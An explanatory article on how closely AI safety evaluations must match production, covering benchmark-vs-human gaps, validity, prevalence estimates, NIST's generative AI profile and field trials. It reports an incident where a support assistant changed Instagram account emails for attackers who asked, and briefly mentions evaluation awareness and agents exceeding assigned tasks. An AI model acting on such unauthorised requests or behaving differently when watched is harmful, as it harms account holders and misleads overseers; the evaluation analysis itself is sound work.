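# Deployment-like evaluation of AI systems: how closely safety tests must match production

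## What makes a test deployment-like?

Before a company releases an AI system, it usually runs safety evaluations, which test how often the system produces harmful output, breaks its operator's rules or lets an attacker misuse it. Most are laboratory tests, which use fixed, written or synthetic tasks and keep the system away from real users and live services. In a deployment-like evaluation, testers make the conditions resemble production, the live service where the system deals with real users or real tasks. The resemblance is always partial, so the term means little unless the testers state which aspects of production they matched. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes pre-release evaluations as common and valuable, but notes that developers run most of them in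 controlled settings that leave out the dynamics of real use.

An online retailer might put a customer-service assistant on its website. Customers type what they want, and the assistant looks up orders, changes delivery addresses, issues refunds and updates the email address on an account. A large language model writes the replies and decides which of these actions to take.

The retailer could begin with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an automatic scoring rule. A widely used one for this work is tau-bench (Yao et al., 2024), which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a second language model plays a customer, following written instructions. The model under test talks to this customer, consults a policy document and calls tools that read and change an invented database. A program then compares the database with the expected result and searches the replies for the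 information the customer needed. The retailer can compare the resulting pass rate with those of other models.

The retailer could instead test the system it is about to deploy, including its own instructions to the model, identity check, refund limit, message filters and a copy of its order records. The testers would type the way customers do. This test could show whether the assistant will change the email address on an account for someone who hasn't logged in. A tau-bench score doesn't measure this, because the login check is not part of the model.

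### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text, while a system is everything the customer meets. For the retailer, the system includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before every conversation), the filters, the tools and their permissions, the database, and the staff who take over when the assistant gets stuck. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) write this as B = f(M, S, C), where B is behaviour, M is the model, S is the scaffold (the software wrapped around the model) and C is the context of use. If the retailer keeps the same model but raises the refund limit, a customer who fools the assistant can do more damage.

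In May 2026 attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant that Meta had authorised to reset passwords and change email addresses. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, the attackers asked for changes to accounts that were not theirs, and the assistant made them. Meta put the number of accounts hacked at over 20,000 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*). A confirmation sent to the address already on file would have stopped the attack, but the software path the assistant used had no such check. The model contributed, because language models in general cannot reliably tell a harmless request from a malicious one. The usual remedy is a hard check in ordinary code, and finding out whether that check exists requires testing the system, not just the model.

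### Seven ways to match production

The most obvious way a test can resemble deployment is in its inputs. Most of the retailer's customers want to know where their parcel is, and a few want a refund that belongs to someone else. Test suites rarely reproduce that mix. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes the usual pre-release prompts as "intentionally selected to be difficult, high severity, or adversarial". Such prompts stress a model in situations that rarely arise, so they are a poor guide to how often it will misbehave across all its conversations with users.

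How users behave can change a test's results even when their requests stay the same. Roboticists speak of a sim-to-real gap when a machine works in a simulator but fails outside it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured such a gap for simulated customers by rerunning tau-bench with 451 people in place of the model that plays the customer. The agent, the 165 tasks and the scoring rule stayed the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and did better with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The transcripts suggest this is because simulated customers tend to give their name, email address and order number in the opening message, stay polite, and seldom push back when the agent errs. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its turns were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0%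 for people. Zhou and colleagues also tried to make a simulator more human by prompting it with a persona based on these findings. In this small trial on 50 tasks, some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall match got worse.

A test can also differ from deployment in its system prompt and safeguards. A tester who uses the model developer's API usually gets the model without the retailer's instructions or filters. Testing without them can still be useful, because it gives an idea of what would happen if the safeguards failed. But a claim about what customers will experience requires a test with the safeguards on, at their launch-day settings.

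Tools bring state with them, meaning whatever the databases, files and outside services contain when they are called. The retailer's real records hold duplicate accounts and half-shipped orders, and its payment service sometimes times out. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out that one run of a coding agent can depend on hundreds of tool calls, as well as on network responses and temporary faults. Test builders remove this kind of disorder. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build customer-facing assistants, acknowledges trading realism for control. Its builders made sure that every policy fact was either in the materials or known to the client, and that the documents agreed with one another, because nobody could grade the results otherwise. In real projects, requirements contradict each other or never get written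 down, and part of the work is noticing what is missing.

Test conversations can also differ from real ones in length. A customer may ask one question or come back four times in two weeks about a missing parcel, and an assistant that behaves well in its first reply may no longer do so by its thirtieth. Williams and colleagues studied deployment simulation, in which testers replay the opening of a real past conversation and let a candidate model (one still awaiting a release decision) write the next reply. They call this a single-turn approximation because it leaves out how the user and the model adapt to each other. In their early trials, simulating several turns did not make the method meaningfully more accurate. This is somewhat reassuring for chat, but it probably does not apply to an agent that works for hours.

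Real consequences are the hardest part of deployment for testers to reproduce. The 451 people in the tau-bench study were playing a role, and none had actually lost a parcel. In production, a refund moves money, an angry customer is really angry, and a thief has a reason to keep trying after repeated refusals.

The last dimension is whether cues reveal that the model is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is under test, whether or not its output mentions this, and it may change how the model behaves. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, separates cues in the task from cues in the environment. For the retailer's assistant, a customer called Jane Doe with order number 12345 would be an environment cue, which testers can remove. A request to hand over a stranger's account is suspicious in itself, so testers who want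 to study such requests cannot remove the cue. The case study argues that this need not invalidate the result, because the model will have the same suspicions in production if the same tasks occur there in the same proportions. Engineering can help with environment cues. For coding tests, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, made simulations more realistic partly by running the model inside an agent harness, the type of software coding agents normally work through.

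### Where the common methods fall

Evaluators mostly use six methods, including the benchmarks and replays of real conversations already mentioned. In red-teaming, testers attack the system. In a sandboxed agent task, the model works with functioning tools inside an isolated copy of a computer environment. Field testing is the structured study of real people using a system under deployment-like conditions. In a limited release, the operator opens the finished system to a small share of its real users. The table shows how deployment-like each method typically is, though evaluators can change this with effort.

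| Method | Inputs | Users | System prompt and safeguards | Tools and state | Length | Consequences | Cues of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Fixed, written tasks | None, or simulated | Absent or generic | None, or an invented database | One reply or a short dialogue | None | Many |
| Red-teaming | Attacks | Testers acting as attackers | Depends on the target: bare model or product | Depends on the target | As long as the attack takes | Contained | Strong, in the task itself |
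| Sandboxed agent task | Written tasks | Often none | Testers' scaffold, or a copy of the product's | Working tools, isolated state | Many steps | Contained | Some, in the environment |
| Replay of real conversations | Sample of past traffic | Real up to the point of replay | Close copy | Hard to restore | Usually one reply | None | Few |
| Field test | People's own words, often on a set task | Recruited people | Product's own | Product's own, perhaps with test accounts | A session | Slight | Few |
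| Limited release | Real | Some of the real users | Product's own | Live | Open-ended | Real | None added |

A limited release matches production on nearly every row because it is production, and any failures affect customers. Rao and colleagues count a system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation". By that definition, the retailer that opens its assistant to 1% of customers has moved from pre-deployment testing to monitoring.

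NIST has tried several methods on the same products. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three levels of testing: model testing with prepared prompts, red-teaming, and field testing to learn how people engage with AI in regular use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications, which people used to plan trips, plan meals or ask about television series without spoilers. NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk.

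| Application | Prepared prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application looked worst under a different method. The television guide did worst with ordinary users, and the meal planner did worst on the prepared prompts, which included requests for burgers that suit a coeliac patient and for hot dogs "the more raw, the better". These results come from a small pilot, and the scores are not fully comparable because the red-teaming and field scores mix expert labels with the testers' own impressions. On expert labels alone, all three applications score between 3.0 and 3.8 in both red-teaming and field testing. Scores on the prepared prompts range from 0.72 to 6.30, with only three to eight prompts per scenario. A few written prompts can make a product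 look much safer or much more dangerous than testing with people does.

### Construct, external and ecological validity

Measurement researchers have separate names for the ways a test can mislead, and a test of the retailer's assistant can mislead in each of these ways.

Construct validity concerns whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The retailer wants to know whether the assistant resolves customers' problems, but tau-bench checks whether a database ended up in the expected state. Zhou and colleagues asked their participants how the conversations had gone. Of the conversations that the scoring program failed, participants judged 70.6% successful, and of those it passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants' judgments are imperfect too, since a customer may be delighted with a refund that the policy forbids. But such a large disagreement means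 that the pass rate and customers' satisfaction are different quantities. The tasks themselves are partly at fault. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark in Japanese, notes that even after revisions tau-bench still contains unsolvable tasks and tasks without a single right answer. Validity also depends on what the score is used to claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) gives the example of a mathematics benchmark, whose scores might indicate skill at mathematics tests or a broader ability to reason. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Similarly, a score for completing orders correctly would be a poor measure of how well the assistant protects accounts.

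External validity is whether a result holds outside the test, for other customers, other months and other versions of the product. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries work through tau-bench retail tasks with the same agent. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white American speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although one of the two groups had only 22 people. A retailer that tested its assistant only with white speakers of Standard American English would have a sound result for them, but it would not hold for many of its customers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists the requirements for applying a test result to deployment: a sample large enough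 to separate signal from noise, test inputs that represent deployment inputs, and success that extends beyond the particular prompts tested.

Ecological validity is how closely the test setting resembles the setting of real use. The polite simulated customer who recites an order number unprompted makes a test less valid in this sense. Such mismatches can lower the agent's score as well as raise it. Seshadri and colleagues found that on retail tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. Some of that is chance, because the researchers had graded difficulty on five runs per task, and failing all five is partly bad luck. Still, the retailer could not correct the simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount.

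A test has ecological validity if its setting resembles real use, and external validity if its results hold beyond the test. People often confuse the two, but the difference matters for deciding how realistic to make a test, because realism is worth adding where it helps the results carry over. Suppose the retailer's refund tool refuses any amount above £200. An engineer can confirm this with a few artificial calls, and the result will hold wherever the same code runs. Now suppose the retailer has its own staff use the assistant for a week on their real orders. The setting is lifelike, but the staff know the returns policy by heart, so the results may not hold for anyone else.

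### Prevalence as a weighted sum

One quantity depends on realistic inputs more directly than any other. Prevalence is the share of real uses in which a given misbehaviour occurs. Divide the traffic into kinds of use that do not overlap. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of all use, and the system fails in a fraction $f_k$ of those cases, then the prevalence is

$$P = \sum_k w_k f_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

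Suppose 1% of the messages to the retailer's assistant are hard prompts, such as a plausible story from somebody who wants a refund sent to a new card, and 99% are ordinary. The retailer is deciding whether to replace its old model with a new one.

| Kind of prompt | Share of traffic | Old model fails | New model fails | Old failures per 100,000 prompts | New failures per 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
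| Hard | 1% | 10% | 5% | 100 | 50 |
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.01% | 0.2% | about 10 | 198 |
| All | 100% | about 0.11% | about 0.25% | about 110 | 248 |

Suppose a tester runs only hard prompts and accurately reports that a new model fails on half as many of them as the old one. After the switch to the new model, customers see more than twice as many failures as before, because it is slightly worse at a very common kind of request that the test left out. Adding more hard prompts would not reveal this.

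Which model is better also depends on the weights. With these failure rates, the two models fail equally often overall when hard prompts make up about 3.7% of traffic, and above that share the new model is the better choice. The weights can also change while the model stays the same. If word spreads that the assistant is generous and hard prompts rise from 1% to 3% of traffic, the old model's prevalence rises from 0.11% to about 0.31%.

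The failure rates, like the weights, are not fixed. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the testers elicit the harm, what their scoring rule counts, which threats they have in mind and how they draw the sample. Testers therefore have to measure the $f_k$ in the formula on the system as customers will use it, with its safeguards on, and apply one definition of failure throughout. It makes sense to compute a separate prevalence for each kind of misbehaviour, since a total that counts a curt reply and a stolen account equally is not very useful.

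The test on hard prompts is still useful. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish existence claims (the system can do this under the observed conditions) from prevalence claims (it does this so often), and a single failure on a hard prompt establishes an existence claim. For some harms, the retailer should care most about that claim, because the weighted sum takes its weights from past traffic, which may not match future traffic. A thief who finds a request that works will send it again, and so will everyone he sells it to, so a kind of use that was rare last month can cause most of the trouble next month.

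## What does the NIST generative AI profile ask for?

NIST asks for deployment-like testing in its July 2024 guidance on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1). The profile is a companion to the general framework for managing AI risk that NIST released in January 2023. Each NIST profile applies that framework to one setting or technology. Both documents are voluntary.

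The framework divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists outcomes under each that an organisation should be able to show it has reached. The profile adds suggested actions under those outcomes. For example, MS-2.3-002 is the second action under outcome 2.3 of the measure function. Miller (2024), in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence*, counts more than 200 actions across 12 categories of risk, from invented facts to help with weapons. NIST included only risks for which it saw evidence in 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

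NIST promised to revise the profile as the technology and the evidence developed. On the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the next event listed after the profile's July 2024 release is an April 2026 concept note for a separate profile on critical infrastructure. NIST seems not to have published a revised edition by December 2026, so the 2024 version is still the current one.

### MEASURE 2.3 and its four actions

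NIST asks for realistic testing in MEASURE 2.3. An organisation should measure its system's "performance or assurance criteria", document the measures, and demonstrate results "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". For the retailer, this means testing the assistant with customers, instructions and order records like its own. NIST lists four actions under this outcome.

MS-2.3-001 is to consider benchmark scores when choosing a model to adapt, either by further training or by connecting it to a store of documents. That is a sensible way to draw up a shortlist, but the retailer has no assistant to test at this stage.

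In a single line, MS-2.3-002, NIST tells organisations to evaluate claims about a model's capabilities "using empirically validated methods". It links this line to only two of the 12 risks, confabulation (confident falsehoods) and information security.

Action MS-2.3-003 is to share the results of pre-deployment testing with the people who can approve a release. They can't stop a launch because of a test result they haven't seen.

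MS-2.3-004 recommends a purpose-built testing environment and gives NIST's Dioptra as the example. Miller describes Dioptra as a platform for measuring how certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. The retailer could learn a lot about attacks from it, but a purpose-built environment doesn't match production unless someone adds the duplicate accounts and payment timeouts of the real service.

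None of these actions covers how to make test conditions similar to deployment. A retailer could compare benchmark scores, choose an accepted method, run it in Dioptra and send the results to the right manager without testing the system in conditions like those in its shop. *MEASURE-2.3*, from myctrl.tools' third-party catalogue of controls, comes closer in its commentary, which states that performance estimates are not enough without a deeper understanding of the context in which people will use the system.

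### Related actions elsewhere in the profile

More practical advice appears under other outcomes. The table lists the actions most relevant to realism, with an invented example of how the retailer could apply each one.

| Action | What NIST suggests | What the retailer might do |
|---|---|---|
| MP-1.2-002 | Check that benchmarks and test participants represent the system's users | Recruit older customers and speakers of several dialects |
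| MP-3.4-004 | Separate tests of human proficiency from tests of AI capability | Give no weight to a pass in a customer-service exam |
| MS-2.5-001 | Avoid extrapolating from narrow, unsystematic and anecdotal assessments | Refuse to launch after one afternoon of good demonstrations |
| MS-2.11-002 | Measure bias through field tests, red-teaming and samples of live traffic | Label a random sample of replies for insulting content |
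| MS-2.13-001 | Model the errors in pre-release metrics and show that each metric captures its concept | Compare automatic pass marks with customers' own verdicts |
| MS-4.2-002 | Observe the system in real-world scenarios | Run a trial with copied records and the live refund rules |

NIST justifies MS-4.2-002 on the grounds that practical environments may reveal problems that "controlled and optimized testing environments" hide. This action arguably fits MEASURE 2.3 better than any of the four that NIST placed there.

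In MS-2.5-001, NIST warns against extrapolating from narrow, non-systematic and anecdotal assessments. The action belongs to MEASURE 2.5, under which an organisation should show that the system it will deploy is valid and reliable, and document how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development. The wording leaves unclear whether an assessment must have all three faults before the warning applies, or only one. A benchmark such as tau-bench is narrow, since it covers two kinds of business, but it is systematic and not anecdotal. The retailer may therefore extrapolate from tau-bench only if the warning is limited to assessments with all three faults. The one-fault reading fits the rest of the profile better, because in an appendix NIST criticises reliance on benchmarks.

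MS-2.11-002, which concerns fairness, is the most concrete of these actions. NIST suggests field tests with particular groups of users to find out how likely they are to encounter biased output. It also suggests having people label denigrating content in a fraction of live traffic, which measures prevalence directly. A random sample of traffic needs no estimate of how common each kind of message is, because common messages turn up in it more often. The method isn't limited to bias, so the retailer could also label the same sample for refunds sent to the wrong person. But it requires live traffic, so the retailer can't use it to decide whether to launch.

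### What the appendix finds wrong with current tests

In Appendix A.1.4, NIST explains that it wants better testing because pre-deployment tests of generative AI may be inadequate, unsystematic or mismatched to the context of deployment. Much of this testing is limited to laboratory conditions, benchmark datasets and computer-only experiments, and the results may not extrapolate to the real world. NIST expects the gap between testing and real-world use to widen because models are sensitive to small changes in prompt wording and people use them in a great variety of settings.

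NIST's examples include video games, intelligence tests and professional licensing exams. Success at these does not guarantee that a system is valid or reliable, even in the domain being tested. A licensing exam works for people partly because examiners can assume many abilities that the exam doesn't test. Someone who can answer questions about contract law can usually also notice that a client has left out a page of the contract. A language model may have the first ability without the second, so an exam result can be much weaker evidence of a model's competence than of a person's.

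NIST says that jailbreaking tests, in which testers try to talk a model out of its restrictions, may not systematically assess validity or reliability either. It also acknowledges that current methods cannot precisely estimate effects that build up over a long time or across a whole society. More realistic conversations would not fix that, because these effects don't occur within any single conversation.

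Appendix A.1.5 gives three remedies, all forms of structured public feedback. Participatory engagement means focus groups, small user studies and surveys, mostly early in development. Organisations can use field testing with large groups to estimate how likely a risk is in real interactions. In red-teaming, the attackers may be members of the public, specialists, a mix of both, or people working with an AI system. NIST says organisations should obtain participants' informed consent and pay them.

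Of these, field testing addresses the diagnosed problem most directly. Red-teaming addresses it only partly, because NIST says it often takes place in a controlled environment and because attackers are not typical customers.

### What the wording leaves open

NIST never defines "empirically validated". In the public draft of its generative AI profile for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, NIST planned to include a glossary in the document and invited readers to propose terms, but in the final version it deferred the glossary to a website. Without a definition, developers could call a benchmark empirically validated based on very different amounts of evidence. One might have run it on many models, while another might have checked its predictions against years of use.

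MS-2.3-002 also covers only claims about capabilities. A few successful tests support a capability claim, such as "The assistant can process a return", but only weakly support a safety claim, such as "The assistant will not send a thief somebody else's refund". NIST covers safety under MEASURE 2.6, where an organisation should demonstrate that its system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, but that outcome does not include the phrase about conditions similar to deployment. Reading "assurance criteria" in MEASURE 2.3 as including safety would close the gap. That reading seems reasonable, though a developer could defend a narrower one from the text.

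NIST doesn't say how close test conditions must be to deployment to count as "similar", or in which respects. Suppose the retailer tests with real customer messages and its real system prompt, but with an empty order database. The retailer could call those conditions similar to deployment, a critic could disagree, and the profile gives no criteria for deciding between them. The choice of test conditions can change the result. In NIST's own ARIA pilot, the meal planner looked much riskier on prepared prompts than in field testing, so a developer free to choose the method could have used that choice to get the result it wanted.

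NIST was probably right not to set one threshold for every sector. The retailer can check its refund limit without a realistic test, but it needs a very realistic one to support a claim about how often customers receive bad advice. NIST could still have asked organisations to list how their test conditions differ from deployment, which would have taken little effort and suited every sector.

### A reading of "empirically validated"

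On one interpretation, which NIST does not state, a method is empirically validated for a given kind of claim when people have used it to make predictions about earlier systems and then checked those predictions against what happened.

For example, when the retailer chose between two models, its test on hard prompts, read as a forecast for all customers, implied that failures would halve. Instead they more than doubled, to 248 per 100,000 prompts. The test would fail validation for forecasting prevalence, although it might pass for finding weaknesses. A second method that had forecast 230 would have earned some trust, and more if it came close again with the next model. For a fair comparison, the retailer would have to write down each forecast before launch and keep the misses in the record.

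Two passages in the profile support this reading. In the appendix, NIST describes structured public feedback as a way to "calibrate and verify traditional measurement methods", which treats evidence from real people as a check on laboratory tests. In MS-2.13-001, NIST also asks for models of measurement error. An organisation can estimate part of that error by repeating a test or comparing graders, but it needs an outside measure to estimate the error that comes from testing under the wrong conditions.

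The reading is demanding, and there are good reasons not to insist on it everywhere. Every method would be unvalidated on first use, and a good record with past models might not carry over to a new one that behaves differently. For some dangers, the outcome can't be observed or would be unacceptable. Nobody should wait for an attack, for example, to find out whether a test of weapons knowledge was accurate. In such cases testers have to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether experts agree that the tasks cover the necessary steps.

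This reading also needs adjusting for capability claims, which are the ones MS-2.3-002 mentions. Users may never call on a capability in production, so its absence from the traffic is weak evidence that the model lacks it. But a claim that a model cannot do something is clearly wrong if users later get the model to do it. OpenAI's deployment simulation suits the reading better, because it forecasts how often a behaviour will occur, and researchers can compare those forecasts with later traffic.

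### NIST's work since 2024

Before publishing the profile, NIST announced plans to measure AI risks in "the context of real-world deployment", with test environments for the behaviour of individual users and groups. ARIA put part of this plan into practice. Evaluators applied all three of its methods to the same products, so they could compare a product's laboratory score with what happened when people used it. This is a step towards validating the laboratory score, though a field test with recruited participants only approximates production.

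NIST has also worked on what a benchmark score means. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST AI 800-3 separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across a larger population of similar questions. The difference shows up in the uncertainty. Suppose a benchmark has $n$ tasks, a tester runs each one $J$ times, and the assistant passes task $i$ with probability $p_i$. By standard statistics, the variance of the measured score is

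$$V_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{J}$$

if the tester cares only about those $n$ tasks, and

$$V_{\text{general}} = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{nJ}$$

if the tasks are a random draw from a larger population in which the pass probability varies from task to task with variance $\sigma_p^2$. Only the last term shrinks as the tester adds runs.

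An assistant that always passed 69 of tau-bench's 115 retail tasks and always failed the other 46 would have a benchmark accuracy of exactly 60%, with no uncertainty, because every rerun would give the same result. As an estimate of its accuracy on similar tasks, however, that 60% would have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, giving a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 69%. Rerunning the benchmark would not narrow this interval. For such estimates, AI 800-3 highlights generalised linear mixed models, a type of regression that can separate a system's ability from the difficulty of individual questions.

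Even generalised accuracy does not meet MEASURE 2.3, because it covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. If the benchmark's customers all politely give their order numbers, the customers in those similar questions will too, and the interval will not include the error from the mismatch with real customers. NIST's draft guidance on running automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, likewise focuses on capabilities, although NIST considers many of its practices useful for measuring other behaviour.

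Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that another NIST effort, the AI Technology Evaluation, will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. Keeping test data private makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, by accident or otherwise, but it doesn't make the questions more like the ones users ask.

The document with most bearing on validation is AI 800-4, the March 2026 report on monitoring by Rao and colleagues. They drew on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sort monitoring after release into six kinds:

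- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service stays up
- human factors, such as how transparent the system is to people
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with rules
- large-scale impacts on human flourishing

A retailer checking its forecasts would mainly use the first and the fourth, comparing the failures and successful attacks it predicted with those it observed.

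Rao and colleagues think such measurements can improve the tests themselves, but they describe "validated methodologies" for monitoring as nascent. This is a problem for the reading offered above, because checking a forecast requires a trustworthy measurement of the outcome. People who monitor deployed systems report that they struggle to detect gradual changes, keep logs across distributed infrastructure and get information about incidents from one another. If the retailer's forecast and its monitoring disagree, either could be wrong. Participants repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring, so practitioners evidently needed more explanation of how to do the field testing that the profile recommends.

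NIST's latest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how to measure uplift, the extra ability that people gain from an AI system. The public comment period opened on 24 November 2026 and runs until 22 February. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI under a September 2026 executive order, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Researchers can estimate uplift by giving similar tasks to people with and without the system. The retailer's logs would show what its customers did with the assistant, but not what they would have managed alone, so measuring uplift requires some departure from production.

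NIST also plans voluntary principles on incidents in which highly capable agents go beyond their assigned task during training or evaluation, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most capable models, so it would cover the company that trained the retailer's model but not the retailer.

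The EU code requires rigorous evaluations to have external validity, as well as internal validity and reproducibility. Results should be calibrated well enough to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test environment. In MEASURE 2.3, NIST instead asks for test conditions that resemble deployment, which is closer to ecological validity. An artificial test whose results carry over to deployment could therefore satisfy the EU's wording but not NIST's.

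Like NIST, the EU sets no numerical threshold, but the code suggests that developers can demonstrate external validity by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. A developer that followed this suggestion would have to disclose the empty order database, and readers of the evaluation could judge whether it mattered for the claim.

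## What have laboratory-only tests missed?

NIST's criticism of laboratory testing is general. Finding out how much a mismatch with production matters requires testing a system in the laboratory, observing people using it, and comparing the results. Good comparisons are scarce because they are so expensive, but four cases from 2025 and 2026 come close. Two are randomised trials in areas where language models had done very well by themselves. The other two are OpenAI's accounts of behaviour that its own tests had not caught. These cases can show how laboratory tests go wrong, but they can't show how often, because tests that get the answer right are rarely written up.

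### Medical advice for the public

A University of Oxford-led study by Andrew Bean and colleagues tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. It appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The researchers and a group of doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They first gave the scenarios directly to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R. According to the Reuters report in Newsmax's *Study* (2026), the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, in 56.3%.

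The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in Britain and randomly assigned them to use either one of the chatbots or whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website. People with a chatbot identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action. A general practitioner who co-authored the trial adds in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that the chatbot users were worse at identifying the condition.

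The drop from 95% to 34% in identifying the illness is large, but the scores for choosing the right action probably matter more for safety. A patient who goes to hospital without knowing the name of the illness is better off than one who knows the name and stays in bed. The models alone chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, and the score fell by about 12 points when people used them. Anyone who looked at both laboratory scores could therefore have seen a warning.

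According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), users often didn't know what to tell the chatbot, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and the chatbots mixed good information with bad. For example, two people described much the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. The chatbot correctly sent the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" to hospital, but advised the other, who wrote of a "terrible" headache, to lie down in a dark room. A co-author also describes users overlooking or forgetting the right condition after a chatbot had mentioned it.

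Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, split the fall into parts. They treat a benchmark as resting on assumptions about how people will use the model, and estimate how much performance disappears when each assumption fails. In terms of accuracy $A$, their formula amounts to

$$A_{\text{benchmark}} - A_{\text{deployment}} \approx \sum_a \Gamma_a,$$

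where $\Gamma_a$ is the loss that comes from assumption $a$. For naming the condition, they get these figures:

| Test condition | Accuracy | Further loss |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write one complete message | 95% | – |
| Patients write one message in their own words | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients and model have a conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| The patient, after the conversation, gives the answer | 34% | 30 points |

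The first two losses, which total 31 points, come from what Raman and colleagues call task assumptions, which testers can check from conversations alone. How the 31 points divide between the two assumptions depends on which one the researchers relax first, but the total doesn't change. The last loss, of 30 points, comes from outcome assumptions, which concern what people do with the model's answers. Nobody measured this loss directly. It is the remainder, so it includes any error in the earlier steps.

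The laboratory test lacked real users, and simulated ones would have been a poor replacement. The co-author notes that language models often perform extremely well in conversations where a second model plays the patient, but may behave very differently with real people. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in customer service, where the 31 user simulators they tested were too cooperative and gave the agent uniformly more positive feedback than people did.

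The Oxford trial also differed from production because participants asked about made-up illnesses. Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher, points out in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own illnesses. Someone in real pain might describe it better than someone working from a written card, or might be too ill to describe it. The trial provides little evidence about which effect is larger.

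### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that a language model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, which consist of knowledge questions and short computer tasks. The best models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps a beginner do laboratory work. The written questions are the "laboratory" test in the AI sense, even though the more realistic test took place in an actual laboratory.

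The study recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 had access to language models and the internet, and 76 had the internet alone. Nobody taught them any technique or told them which materials to use. The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that together model the making of a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group they came from.

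Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes, the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it, so the trial does not show that the models were useless to novices.

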